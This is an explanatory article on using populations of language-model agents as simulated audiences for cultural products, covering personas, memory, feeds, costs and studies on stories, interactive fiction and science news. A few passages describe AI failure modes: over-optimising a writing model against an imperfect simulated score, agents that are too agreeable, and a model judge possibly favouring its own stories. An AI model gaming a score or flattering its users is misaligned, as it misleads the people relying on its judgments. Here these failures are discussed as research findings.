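# Testing stories, music, advertisements and designs on simulated societies of AI agents

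## What does it mean to test a cultural product on a simulated society?

A simulated society is a population of AI agents that act as people and can see and respond to one another. Researchers and companies propose using such populations, and simpler versions of them, as test audiences for stories, songs, films, advertisements, headlines and designs. These cultural products succeed or fail by how people respond to them, and the aim is to learn something about that response before the work reaches real people.

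Suppose a publisher has a finished crime novel with two possible openings, one that starts with the body and one that starts with the detective's childhood. The publisher sets up 1,000 simulated readers, gives the first version to twenty of them, and lets every reader who likes it recommend it to others. Then the publisher resets the population and repeats the run with the second version. The publisher can then compare how many readers each opening reached and read the comments they left.

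Each of the 1,000 readers runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. The model can continue almost any text the user supplies, which is called the prompt. A prompt might describe a 41-year-old nurse who reads two thrillers a month, include the first chapter, and ask whether she would read on. The description of the nurse is called a persona. The same model can produce the answers of all 1,000 readers, with a different prompt for each.

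Personas can strongly affect simulated users' answers. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve studies with simulated users, run for industry partners. In one study, four kinds of simulated clinical specialist reviewed the same patient record. The specialist's profession almost entirely determined what the reviewer put first, with an association of 0.928 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers left out the persona descriptions, the association fell to 0.063. These figures don't show whether real pharmacists and pathologists differ as sharply, and an association that strong would be remarkable in any group of humans.

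Prompting leaves the model itself unchanged. Fine-tuning alters it: the developer continues the model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples, until its outputs fit them better. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, compared the two on records from Upworthy, a news site that had shown different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen readers and counted the clicks. They prompted a small model to pick the headline it would click, and its choice matched the readers' in 53.7% of 2,892 pairs, where a coin would get 50%. After they fine-tuned the same model on clicks from earlier tests, it matched in 86.5%. Basing a simulated audience on data about real people in this way, or by putting the data into the prompt, is grounding. (These figures come from one model judging headlines by itself, with no population around it.)

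A reward is a score used to train a model. The developer has the model produce many outputs, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Chatbot developers commonly get the scores from a second model trained to predict which answers human raters prefer. A simulated audience could supply the scores instead.

### One model, a panel or a society

For less money, the publisher could ask a chatbot to rate both openings out of ten, which gives one opinion from no particular kind of reader. Or it could set up a simulated panel, in which many personas judge the openings without seeing each other's verdicts.

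In *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models* (2023), Liu, Yen and colleagues built a panel of this kind for everyday and business messages. For a company head announcing a new phone, OpenAI's model GPT-4 wrote thirty candidate announcements and listed the audiences that mattered, such as customers and the press. It then compared the candidates two at a time from each audience's point of view. A candidate scored 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie, with more important audiences weighted more heavily, and the highest total won.

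In a simulated society, readers' verdicts reach other readers, and this can change the result even if every agent has the same taste it had in the panel. If 55% of readers like the first opening and 50% like the second, a panel of 1,000 gives the first a modest lead of 550 to 500. In the society, suppose each opening starts with twenty readers, and everyone who likes it passes it to two people who have not read it. Each reader then brings in an average of 1.1 new readers for the first opening and 1 for the second. After ten rounds, the first opening has reached about 370 readers and the second 220.

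That calculation leaves out that a recommendation can change what the next reader thinks of the book. A panel can measure only a work's intrinsic appeal, meaning how popular it is when each person judges it without knowing what others chose. In a cascade, readers follow those who chose earlier, and later readers follow them in turn, so a book of middling intrinsic appeal may become very popular.

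*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the usual way to experiment on a simulated society, which is to change one thing about the simulated platform and measure the effect on the whole group over many runs. The publisher would need many runs too, because the result of a single run may depend on which agents happened to get the book first. The survey also describes agents that dropped deviant behaviour after others criticised it, so agents do influence one another. How closely this resembles influence between people is a separate question, and most published tests of cultural products avoid it by using panels.

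### Forecasts, revisions and rewards

The publisher may want no more than a forecast. To choose between two finished openings, it only needs a simulated audience that puts them in the right order. The audience can overrate both by two points, or prefer the better one for a silly reason, and the publisher still prints the right book. (A forecast of copies sold is harder, since then the levels matter as well.)

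If the publisher wants to know what to fix, the reasons have to be right. According to *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), useful feedback should be specific to the story, identify its biggest problem, and improve the story if the writer follows it. *PREFINE* (2025) prompts a model to act as a literary critic who knows one user's tastes, then refines the story using the critic's comments. An editor who took the preferences of Jung and An's prompted model as advice would have made headlines worse, because the model favoured headlines phrased as questions, which in fact drew fewer clicks.

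A developer can also do without the editor and train the writing model on the simulated audience's verdicts. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) has models with different reader profiles choose between explanations of fact-checks, then trains a rewriting model on their choices. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) simulates readers who answer questions before and after reading a piece of science news, and uses the improvement in their answers as the optimisation target.

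The writing model's output drifts towards whatever scores well, even when the high score is a mistake. Liu and colleagues saw a small version of this problem with only thirty candidates and no training. In a scenario about haggling over a vase, the simulated audience's top-ranked message offered to promote the artisan's work on social media in exchange for a discount. Human raters gave messages with that offer an average of 5.56 out of 10, against 6.20 for the rest. Once the researchers removed the advice to make this offer, the human rating of the simulation's top-ranked message rose from 5.85 to 6.60.

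Picking the best of thirty candidates optimises only mildly for a simulation's score, while training a model on that score optimises for it far more strongly. Over-optimisation means pushing a work or a model so far towards an imperfect score that the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. A simulation used to supply reward therefore has to give accurate scores to works that nobody has written yet, especially the odd ones that training favours because the simulation scores them too highly.

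### Why feedback on taste is hard to get

Testing on a simulated society is worth the trouble only because people's reactions are expensive to collect. To get twenty ratings for each of about 600 short messages, Liu and colleagues recruited 652 people and paid them 12 dollars an hour. Ratings of novels would be far more expensive, since a novel takes days to read and a message takes seconds. In *Generative AI as a tool for market research*, Stackpole reports the view of MIT's John Horton that response rates in market research have plummeted and that answers take too long to arrive. Horton argues that a company might test three or four variants of something but never 700,000, and he recommends using simulation to rehearse expensive research on people. He co-founded a platform for research with digital personas, so he has an interest in the matter, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute. Zhu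 and colleagues point out that live tests also often show unproven designs to existing customers, and a bad design may damage the relationship with them.

People also disagree, and they seem to disagree more when a work is unusual. In seven of Liu and colleagues' eight scenarios, raters disagreed more about messages that used unorthodox advice. Whole audiences can differ too. In a history of Hollywood test screenings, Mikulic (2025) recounts how the studio RKO previewed Orson Welles's *The Magnificent Ambersons* in two California cities. The Pasadena audience was clearly enthusiastic, while a younger, more working-class audience in Pomona was ambivalent. RKO used Pomona's negative comments as a pretext for recutting the film against Welles's wishes. Even with data from both screenings, the studio had to decide whose taste counted, and anyone who picks the personas for a simulated audience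 makes the same decision.

Tastes also change. Jung and An trained their model on headline tests from before October 2014 and checked it on tests from the following seven months. Success on those later tests is weak evidence that the model would work on headlines written today.

A work's success also depends partly on more than individual reactions to it. Studios hold sneak previews partly to stimulate word of mouth, as a Universal executive explains in The Christian Science Monitor's *Sneak Previews Still Give Movies Big Boost*. A questionnaire can establish that a viewer enjoyed the film, but it is less reliable for predicting whether she will bring friends to see it and whether they will bring friends of their own.

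### Kinds of success

"Success" can mean several things, and a book can have one kind without the others. People may like it, give it their attention, share it or buy it, and readers may still admire it decades later.

People can easily like an offer without buying it. In one of Zhu and colleagues' studies, a panel of simulated customers considered a subscription with a cheaper introductory offer. About 98% called it a good deal, but only about 51% said they would subscribe. The main objection was the recurring payments. Both figures are stated preferences, meaning what people, or models acting as people, say they like or would do. Revealed preferences are what people actually click, watch, share or buy, and a simulated customer has no money to lose. Zhu and colleagues therefore offer their results as hypotheses to test on humans.

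People can also buy a cultural product before they know whether they like it. According to Time's *Cinema*, in 1946 more than a quarter of American moviegoers bought tickets knowing nothing about the film except its title. Pollster George Gallup's company Audience Research therefore measured "Want-to-See" from a film's theme, title and cast before filming began. In its tests, the title *Hitler's Children* did very well and *The Master Race* did badly, although the two films had almost the same theme.

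How well a model predicts attention also depends on how attention is measured. When Jung and An repeated their comparison on other behaviour, fine-tuning beat prompting by 20 points at predicting likes on short videos. On news clicks, it only tied with a prompted model that had the reader's history. On watch time, no method that used text alone did much better than chance, perhaps because people click on what they expect to see but keep watching because of footage that the text does not contain.

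Lasting esteem is the hardest to test, if only because it takes decades to observe. Mikulic gives the example of Douglas Sirk's melodrama *Magnificent Obsession* (1954). Its mostly female audiences made it popular, mostly male critics dismissed it, and scholars later reinterpreted Sirk's Hollywood films as a critique of suburban conformity. A simulated audience could have matched any one of these verdicts and missed the other two.

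### From test screenings to generative agents

Mikulic writes that studios have shown unfinished films to ordinary moviegoers since the 1920s, and have changed endings, removed musical numbers and shelved films based on their reactions. The mogul Adolph Zukor preferred to sit in a cinema and turn around to watch the audience, according to the University of Notre Dame's account of a book by Susan Ohmer on Gallup's Hollywood years. Gallup introduced sampling and polls. He estimated that 56.5 million Americans were waiting to see *Gone With the Wind*, and by 1946, according to Time, his company claimed it could forecast an unreleased film's box-office takings to within 10%. Critics were already complaining that surveys stifled innovation.

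Radio research produced the focus group. Quirk's describes an early session in which a little over a dozen listeners pressed buttons for "like" and "dislike" while a machine recorded them. These listeners resembled a panel, but once such a group begins to talk, it becomes a very small society in which one confident member can persuade the others. Herta Herzog took the method into advertising when she joined the McCann Erickson agency in 1943, according to Out of the Question's *Methods for Studying Mass Media*. In film, Joseph Farrell founded the National Research Group in 1978, according to On the Media, and Mikulic writes that the firm had a monopoly on Hollywood market research through the 1980s and 1990s.

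The move from sampling people to simulating them had begun by 1960. Bunk's *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future* describes how the company modelled that year's American electorate on a computer. Its scientists sorted voters into 480 types and issues into 52 clusters, so that a campaign could try out a speech on the model before giving it. By 1963 Simulmatics was selling advertisers a simulation called Media-Mix, at up to 7,000 dollars for one advertising schedule. For that price, the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting (1963) lists an estimate of how many people the schedule would reach and how often, but nothing about whether they would like the advertisement. Spicer's *The People Machine* (2020) notes that the company closed in 1971, and Digital Trends judges that it never really succeeded in its grand plans.

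Later researchers who simulated interacting people mostly wrote the rules of behaviour by hand, which kept the results easy to interpret and the agents crude. Language models made it possible to do without such rules. *Social Simulacra* (2022) used one to fill planned online communities with thousands of members, complete with posts, replies and antisocial behaviour, so that designers could revise a community's design before launch. A year later Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put 25 agents in a small simulated town. A generative agent is a language model with a persona, a stored memory and the ability to plan and act over time. The researchers specified that one agent wanted to throw a Valentine's Day party, and over two simulated days the invitation passed from agent to agent until a group turned up together at the right time. (They add that such verbs are shorthand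 and imply no human-like agency.)

Park and colleagues tested whether the behaviour looked believable, and they had no real town to compare it with. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) summarises later work that compared agents with real individuals. Researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and put each transcript into a model's prompt to create an agent representing that person. On the General Social Survey, a standard American questionnaire, the agents reproduced the interviewees' answers 85% as accurately as the interviewees reproduced their own two weeks later. The agents answered separately, as a panel, and the questions concerned social attitudes, personality and economic games rather than books or songs.

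## How is a simulated society built, and how does a work pass through it?

A record label that wants to test an unreleased song on a simulated society has to decide which listeners to simulate, what to tell the model about them, what they remember, whose posts they see and how they can respond. *Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025) combines these choices in a loop. In each round, the environment, the program that stands in for the platform, gives every agent an observation, such as the posts at the top of its feed. The agent's language model combines the observation with the agent's persona and memory to produce an action. The environment then updates the platform with all the agents' actions and builds the next round's observations from the result.

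Agents never contact each other directly in this scheme. If Ana comments on the song, Ben learns of it only because the environment copies her comment into his next observation. Without that copying, the society would be a panel. Agents can also influence each other without conversing. Kuroki and colleagues include simulated markets and auctions in which agents affect one another only by changing their shared environment, and a play count beside a song title works the same way.

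### Whom to simulate, and what to tell the model about them

The simplest persona is a list of demographic facts. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026), the simulated participants all run on one small model. Each prompt lists a real survey respondent's gender, age, politics, religion, education and income, and instructs the model to answer as that specific person without hedging. The prompt can also include the respondent's answers to earlier questions.

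*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much better a model simulates people when it knows more about them. It is a newer version of the interview study that Stanford HAI summarised. The researchers recruited the 1,052 participants with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. In two-hour interviews, an AI voice interviewer asked about their life story and their views on society, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. For each participant, the researchers gave a model different kinds of information and counted how many of the person's survey answers it matched.

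| Basis for the answers | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Stanford HAI's figure of 85% came from the earlier version. In the newer version, which uses Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, agents based on interviews are 87% as accurate as the participants' own second answers (69.4 divided by 79.5). That ratio makes the method look better than it is, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% by the same calculation. Demographic prompts did barely better than that, and they also tend to produce agents that give very similar answers, a problem called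 persona collapse.

When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%, and with bullet-point summaries it was 68.7%. So the facts seem to matter more than how the person talks. The interviews directly answered about one in ten survey questions, and for about four in ten they contained evidence from which the model could infer the answer. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

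A life story may reveal much less about taste in music. The researchers warn that an interview about fashion would not be worth collecting for a task about exercise, so the label would probably need its own interviews. Participants in the study received 60 dollars for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. The results from the economic games are also a concern for the label, because buying a song is likewise a choice with money at stake. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in the games was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, compared with 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. All of this is panel evidence. Park and two of his co-authors have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, though they designed the study and collected its data before that.

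A builder can instead start from records of what people did. In *SimUSER*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) have a model summarise a person's likes and dislikes from 50 items in their viewing history and then propose five personas, each with an age, an occupation and a personality. To choose among the five, they ask the model to act as each persona and rate items from the person's own history and from other people's. They keep the persona whose ratings most favour the person's own items over the others.

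Bougie and Watanabe then showed 20 items to each of 1,000 agents and asked which ones its human counterpart had interacted with. For films, the agents were right 79% of the time when half the items came from the person's history. Accuracy fell to 68% when only two of the twenty did, although an agent that rejected everything would have scored 90%. Each agent browsed alone, so this too is panel evidence, and the model may well have read about many of the films during training, which it cannot have done with an unreleased song. Survey answers and film choices are too different for a direct comparison of the two methods, but listening histories look like the better place to start for a song. (A developer can also train the model on such records, as Jung and An did with headline clicks.)

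### Memory, reflection and planning

A persona stays the same throughout a run, so an agent with only a persona would hear the song as if for the first time in every round. The usual remedy is a memory stream, which comes from the town of 25 agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023. A memory stream is a list of dated sentences recording everything an agent has perceived or done. The list starts with the agent's persona, a one-paragraph description in which each phrase is stored as a separate memory.

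The list soon grows too long for a prompt, and it can distract the model even when it fits. The program therefore gives each memory a score and passes only the highest-scoring ones to the model:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of simulated hours since the agent last retrieved the memory, so it halves in just under six days. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when it stores the memory. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Relevance is how closely the memory's embedding matches that of the current situation. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The program then rescales all three quantities so that the lowest value among the agent's memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The formula can weight the three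 differently, but Park and colleagues gave each a weight of 1.

Retrieval alone gives an agent facts but few conclusions. When the researchers asked an agent called Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with, he chose the dorm neighbour he passed most often, though they had never had a real conversation. So the program also has agents reflect. Once the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the model gets the agent's latest 100 memories and proposes three questions about them. This happened two or three times a simulated day. The program retrieves memories relevant to each question, and the model draws general conclusions from them, noting which memories support each one. The program adds these conclusions to the memory stream. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

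Planning keeps an agent's behaviour consistent over a day. Without it, Klaus would eat lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one. The model drafts the day in five to eight parts, then splits these into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The agent can revise the plan when something happens. A simulated listener using a music feed has less need for a schedule, but reflection could matter a good deal, because an agent that has skipped several ballads can conclude that it dislikes them.

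A hundred people ranked interview answers by how believable they were. Answers from agents with the full design ranked first, and the ratings fell as the researchers removed reflection, then planning, then memory. Answers that people wrote in character ranked second to last.

News spread through the society, but the agents lost some of it. In two days, the number of agents who knew about the Valentine's party rose from one to thirteen. Five of the twelve who heard about it from others came, and four of the seven absentees had expressed interest but never planned to go. One agent remembered what he meant to discuss at the party but was unsure whether there was a party. The agents were also too agreeable, which would make them far too easy to please as an audience. Isabella, the host, rarely turned down a suggestion, and after enough of them she said she was very interested in literature.

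### Feeds and actions

The network determines whose reactions an agent can see. A builder can invent the links between agents or copy them from a real community, as in *EcoLANG* (2025), where the agents start with the profiles, past tweets and follow links of real Twitter users. The simulation may also include a recommender, a program that chooses posts for each agent's feed.

In *OASIS*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built imitations of X and Reddit that can hold up to a million agents. According to *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), which extends the system, the recommender selects posts by the agent's interests or by a "hot score" for current popularity. Each agent then picks from 23 actions, such as posting, commenting and following. All agents act at the same time, so none can copy another until the next round, as they could if they acted one after another.

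The most common action should be to do nothing. The prompt in *EcoLANG* tells agents that most of the time they don't feel like reposting or liking a post. A sentence like that can decide whether a song spreads, so a builder who sets how often agents act by feel partly determines the result in advance. The publisher's first opening, for example, spread because each reader brought in an average of 1.1 others. If slightly more reticent agents had brought in 0.9, its audience would have died out.

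Bougie and Watanabe's agents can watch or skip an item, open it for details, turn the page or leave, and the model takes their fatigue into account. The agents in *SimSpark* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025) give reasons for abstaining as well as for acting. The label wants to know why people skip its song, and real listeners seldom explain. But the model writes the agents' reasons, and a plausible reason may have little to do with what produced the choice.

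### Getting a song into a prompt

A song may reach the agents without its music. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reruns Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among songs by unknown bands, and some of them could see how popular each song was. The agents received only lyrics, because few models accept audio and processing it for more than 160,000 agents would have cost too much. The researchers also used newly generated songs, because a model might have learned from its training data how popular the original ones were.

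Agents given only a song's lyrics cannot judge its melody, voice or tempo. Two recordings of the same song are identical inputs, so the simulation cannot help a label choose between an acoustic version and a dance mix. Lyrics are more useful for studying how agents influence each other, since such a study only requires options for the agents to choose between.

Models receive even less of a film. *Predicting Movie Hits Before They Happen with LLMs* (2025) gives models a film's metadata (its catalogue information) and finds that they predict hits significantly better than simpler methods do. It uses no simulated population. Gallup's "Want-to-See" interviewees had little more information, so the approach may be suited to predicting whether people will buy a ticket, but it can hardly predict whether they will enjoy the film.

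Simulations often give agents captions instead of pictures. Bougie and Watanabe use OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe each film's thumbnail, including its emotional tone and selling points, and add the description to the agents' prompts. This takes little computation because every agent can use the same caption. However, the agents can't respond to visual details the caption leaves out or judge for themselves whether the picture is attractive.

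### Three rounds with five agents

The label's song is a slow ballad about leaving a harbour town. Suppose the label gives the lyrics to a society of five agents and runs one round per simulated day. Ben and Cleo follow Ana, Cleo and Dov follow Ben, and Eve follows Dov.

In the first round, the environment shows the lyrics to Ana and Cleo. Ana, whose persona mentions a fishing family, gives the song five out of five and comments that it is about the day a family sells its boat. Cleo, who collects music for running, takes the song for a slow break-up ballad and skips it. Both store what they did in memory, and the others have nothing to remember yet.

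In the second round, Ana's comment appears in Ben's and Cleo's feeds. Ben opens the song, likes it and reposts it. His memory now holds the comment, the lyrics and his own repost. Cleo does nothing, but the comment still goes into her memory stream.

In the third round, Ben's repost puts the lyrics in front of Cleo and Dov. Dov ignores them and remembers a ballad he didn't care for. For Cleo, the program scores her memories against the song. Say that the model rated the comment 6 for importance, the skipped ballad 2 and this morning's coffee 1, and that their relevance before rescaling is 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1. Cleo last used both memories of the song a day ago, and made the coffee within the last hour. After rescaling, the scores are:

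| Cleo's memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's comment about the boat | 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.86 |
| Skipping a slow break-up ballad | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Making coffee | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the prompt has room for only one memory, the model gets Ana's comment along with the lyrics. It then treats the song as one about a boat, and Cleo shares it. The label can check whether the comment made the difference by repeating the run without it. The memory of the skipped ballad then ranks first with a score of 2, and Cleo quite likely skips the song again. A panel would have recorded only her first reaction.

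After three rounds the song has reached four of the five agents, and two of them have passed it on. It will probably never reach Eve, who follows only Dov.

The label still has to turn these results into a verdict, using a measure such as the average rating, the number of agents reached or the number of shares. It should choose the measure before the run, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick whichever looks best. A panel makes this simpler. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) has a fixed panel of ten personas score competing headlines, and compares the panel with a generic reader who gives the same number of scores, so that any advantage the panel shows doesn't come just from having more scores.

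Like the publisher, the label needs many runs. The Music Lab rerun uses parallel worlds that start with no choices made and develop separately. To measure each song's intrinsic appeal, it also uses a world in which agents can't see each other's choices. A song that does well there and in most of the parallel worlds is more likely to succeed than one that became popular in only one.

### Why most agents end up as simple rules

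Simulating two days in Park and colleagues' town of 25 agents cost thousands of dollars and took several days. Prices have changed since 2023, but the cost still depends on the number of agents, the number of rounds, how often each agent calls the model in a round, and the length of the prompts. The calls add up because an agent may need the model to rate its memories, reflect and plan before it responds to a song.

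Detailed grounding makes each of these calls longer. The interviews by Park, Zou and colleagues average 6,491 words. If 1,000 agents call the model once in each of 14 rounds with a full transcript in the prompt, the model processes about 91 million words of interviews. Using summaries instead would greatly reduce that amount and lower accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Builders save far more computation by using the language model for only a few agents. *GASim* (2026) describes the usual hybrid, in which language models run the opinion leaders and numerical rules run everyone else. One common rule, bounded confidence, represents each ordinary agent's opinion as a number and moves it towards a neighbour's if the two are close enough. Suppose agents move halfway towards any opinion within 0.3 of their own. A listener at 0.4 who meets a neighbour at 0.6 moves to 0.5. If she then meets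 one at 0.9, she stays at 0.5. Applying this rule takes very little computation, even for a million listeners.

*SocioVerse2* (2026) connects the two groups through "mirror agents". Each opinion leader has a double among the rule-based agents. After the leader writes a message, the program scores the message's stance and intensity and overwrites the double's opinion with these scores, so that ordinary agents can react to it. The researchers expected the running time to depend only on the number of leaders. They also replaced the rule with a language model in ten rule-based models, and the outcomes matched the rule's about as closely as repeated runs of the rule matched each other. So using a simple rule seems to lose little when it already covers what an agent has to do.

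*Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change* (2024) reports that its hybrid simulations cost 20 to 30 dollars per event, for 14 rounds with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. To save more money, the researchers generated the leaders' messages once and reused them in ten runs of the rule-based crowd. The crowd could vary from run to run, but the leaders could not respond to it.

All of these hybrids simulate opinion in general, but simulating how people respond to a song is more demanding. A rule-based listener has no access to the lyrics, so it can't mistake a song about a boat for one about a break-up, or write the comment that changes Cleo's mind. *SocioVerse* (2025) recommends rules for marginal users with little influence, which assumes the builder knows in advance who they are. *GASim* tries to relax this assumption by choosing the leaders again as opinions around them change. But if a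 song takes off because an obscure listener says something memorable about it, a hybrid will miss it unless that listener was being run by a language model at the time.

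## Which kinds of works have been tested this way, and by whom?

Researchers have tried simulated audiences on short stories, stand-up comedy, interactive fiction, science news, films, books, video games and advertisements. Some work at universities, others at companies with large catalogues or many customers, including Netflix, Comcast and a Toyota subsidiary. Some of their systems use the simulated audience to rank finished works, while others use it to help write them. In all of the systems described below, each simulated person judges alone, so the evidence concerns panels and, in several cases, a single simulated reader.

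### Stories

*PREFINE* tailors a story to a particular person by having a language model act as that person and critique drafts. If a woman has reviewed four films online, for example, the system gives the model the films' synopses, her reviews and her scores out of ten, and has it describe her taste in a paragraph. A second prompt tells the model to act as her and write three to five criteria for judging a story, such as whether the villain has a believable motive. The simulated critic then scores a draft on each criterion, explains the scores and proposes changes, and another prompt rewrites the draft accordingly. The scoring and rewriting repeat up to seven times. Every step uses Meta's model Llama 3.3.

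Fourteen graduate students tested the results. Each first rated and commented on some stories, which gave the program a history to work from, and then read four sets of three new stories. The stories in a set shared a premise but came from different methods. For one, the writing model simply had the student's history in its prompt. For another, it revised its draft against a fixed list of general virtues such as coherence and surprise. The third came from the simulated critic. The students gave the critic's version an average rank of 1.35 out of 3, the general revision 1.98 and the version with the history in the prompt 2.67.

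The general revision went through as many rounds as the critic's, so extra polishing doesn't explain the difference between them. It's less clear that the critic captured anything specific to each student. The researchers could have tested this by giving each student some stories revised by another student's critic. If those had scored just as well, the critic would have been supplying better criteria in general. Students who thought the criteria suited them did give the stories higher scores, but *PREFINE* acknowledges that some of them may just have been generous raters.

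*PREFINE* also used language models as judges, on far more stories. On long plots, the critic's version beat the version with the history in the prompt in 67% of comparisons. The judge compared each pair twice, in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs where its choice changed. This removed 499 of 955 pairs on average, so the 67% describes only about half of the pairs. On short film synopses, a variant with neither the written description of the user nor the criteria scored 7.53 out of 10, against 7.49 for the full system. The students' stories were also short, and the students might have liked that simpler variant just as much, but they never saw it.

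A verdict on a whole story doesn't tell a writer where it drags. Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, simulate a reader's response after every segment instead. Two of the four authors work at Netflix. Their system has three parts, each a language model:

1. The simulated reader reads the story so far and rates its suspense, or its humour, from 0 to 100.
2. The steering model predicts what the rating should be after the next segment. The researchers fine-tuned it on the simulated reader's ratings of stories and comedy routines by people.
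3. The writing model drafts six versions of the next segment, aiming at the predicted rating. The system keeps the draft whose rating comes closest, and the cycle starts again.

The aim is to make the ratings rise and fall as they do in human work, not to make them as high as possible. One example continues a comedian's routine about school maths. Without steering, Alibaba's model Qwen put a punchline in each of the next two segments. The comedian used the first segment only to set up the joke, and in the second compared the new method to a host who sends a guest at the front door round to the back. With steering, Qwen also delayed the punchline. A system that simply maximised the humour score would probably joke constantly, as the unsteered model did.

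Steering brought the curve of ratings 12% to 35% closer to that of the human original than the unsteered models did. Fine-tuning the writing model directly on stories sometimes matched this, but reduced coherence by up to 30%. These figures slightly overstate how well steering works, because they use the closest of ten attempts at each story and because the model that grades the finished stories also chose among the drafts.

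Li and colleagues checked their simulated reader against people. When two of its ratings differed by less than 10 points, the difference was a poor guide to how human readers would respond. For gaps of more than 20 points, the researchers showed people a human continuation and two generated ones, and asked which generated one affected the reader more like the human one did. The simulated reader agreed with the majority of five people on 82.5% of the suspense stories and 72.2% of the comedy stories. It is accurate enough to help the publisher find a long flat stretch in its crime novel, but not to choose between two similar drafts of a scene. The researchers didn't fully compare the writing methods using human readers, because people disagree so much about suspense and humour that the comparison would have needed a very large number of ratings.

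### Interactive fiction

A simulated reader of interactive fiction makes choices that change the story. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NARRA-GYM for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents*, tested nine language models as storytellers with eight simulated users. A session starts from a few sentences about how the user feels. The storyteller invents a setting, characters and an outline in acts, and the user then chooses among options or types a reply. The program tracks clues and unresolved conflicts and steps in if the plot stalls. After eight exchanges in the same scene, for example, it requires a concrete change such as a revelation or a new location. At the end, three other models read the transcript and score it from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, seven about the story and four about the user's experience, such as whether the user would want another session.

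The simulated users differ mainly in what they are struggling with and what kind of comfort they reject. Priya, an illustrator with lupus, is tired of being called inspirational. Mei is a doctoral student who avoids her dissertation and hates herself for it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score of the nine storytellers but did worst with Mei, because it treated her shame as a time-management problem before acknowledging it. The prose was fine, so a test of writing quality alone would have missed this fault, which is a good argument for using personas.

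Averages over the eight users can also hide failures. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with an average story score of 3.48, but its scores ranged from 1.38 to 4.52 depending on the user. Each storyteller met each user only once, so only repeated sessions could show whether a single low score was bad luck.

Twelve people then played stories based on their own experiences, in 80 sessions of about twenty minutes each. They ranked the same two storytellers at the top as the model judges did. This agreement matters because Sonnet 4.6 was one of the judges and might have favoured its own stories. The rankings differed below the top two. People liked the stories by Qwen3.5 and ByteDance's Doubao considerably more than the judges did, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on user experience with people than with the judges.

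People and judges differed most on whether the user would want to come back, and much less on whether the story was relevant and coherent. Huang and colleagues suggest that a player enjoys a twist partly because she helped cause it, and that a judge reading the transcript misses this. This is plausible, but the main rankings also rest on different stories, some from simulated users and some from real ones, which could explain part of the disagreement. A game studio could use such judges to eliminate the weakest storytellers, but it would need players to choose among the middling ones.

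The scores depend heavily on which model is the judge. For the same sessions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini gave an average score of 1.97 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 3.58. A studio can learn very little from a score of 3 out of 5 for its game unless it knows which model gave the score and what that model usually gives.

### Science news

*KnowledgeGain* judges articles by how much readers learn from them, with little regard to taste. Readers answer six questions before reading each article and again afterwards, without looking back at it. The article's score is the increase in the share of correct answers. In a first study with 30 science and engineering undergraduates, the score distinguished plausibly between formats. After reading, the students answered about 80% of the questions correctly for professional news articles, 75% for the scientists' own abstracts and 49% for posts on X.

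A language model makes a poor stand-in for these students because it has too much knowledge. Even when prompted to act like a student, it works out the right answers from hints in the wording and never responds that it doesn't know. The researchers weakened their simulated reader step by step. They gave it one of five personas based on how the students had answered, then had it write a short recollection of the article and answer from that alone. They also added "I do not know" as a possible answer. Finally, they had the model assign a probability to every answer, and the program drew an answer at random according to those probabilities, so that the simulated reader would sometimes miss questions the model could answer correctly.

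| Simulated reader | Average error in the share of correct answers | Correlation with people's learning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0.61 | −0.06 |
| With personas | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Also answers from a recollection | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Also may answer "I do not know" | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Also draws answers by probability | 0.33 | 0.26 |

(Each row keeps the features of the rows above it. A correlation of 1 would mean that simulated and human learning rise and fall together exactly, and 0 that they are unrelated.)

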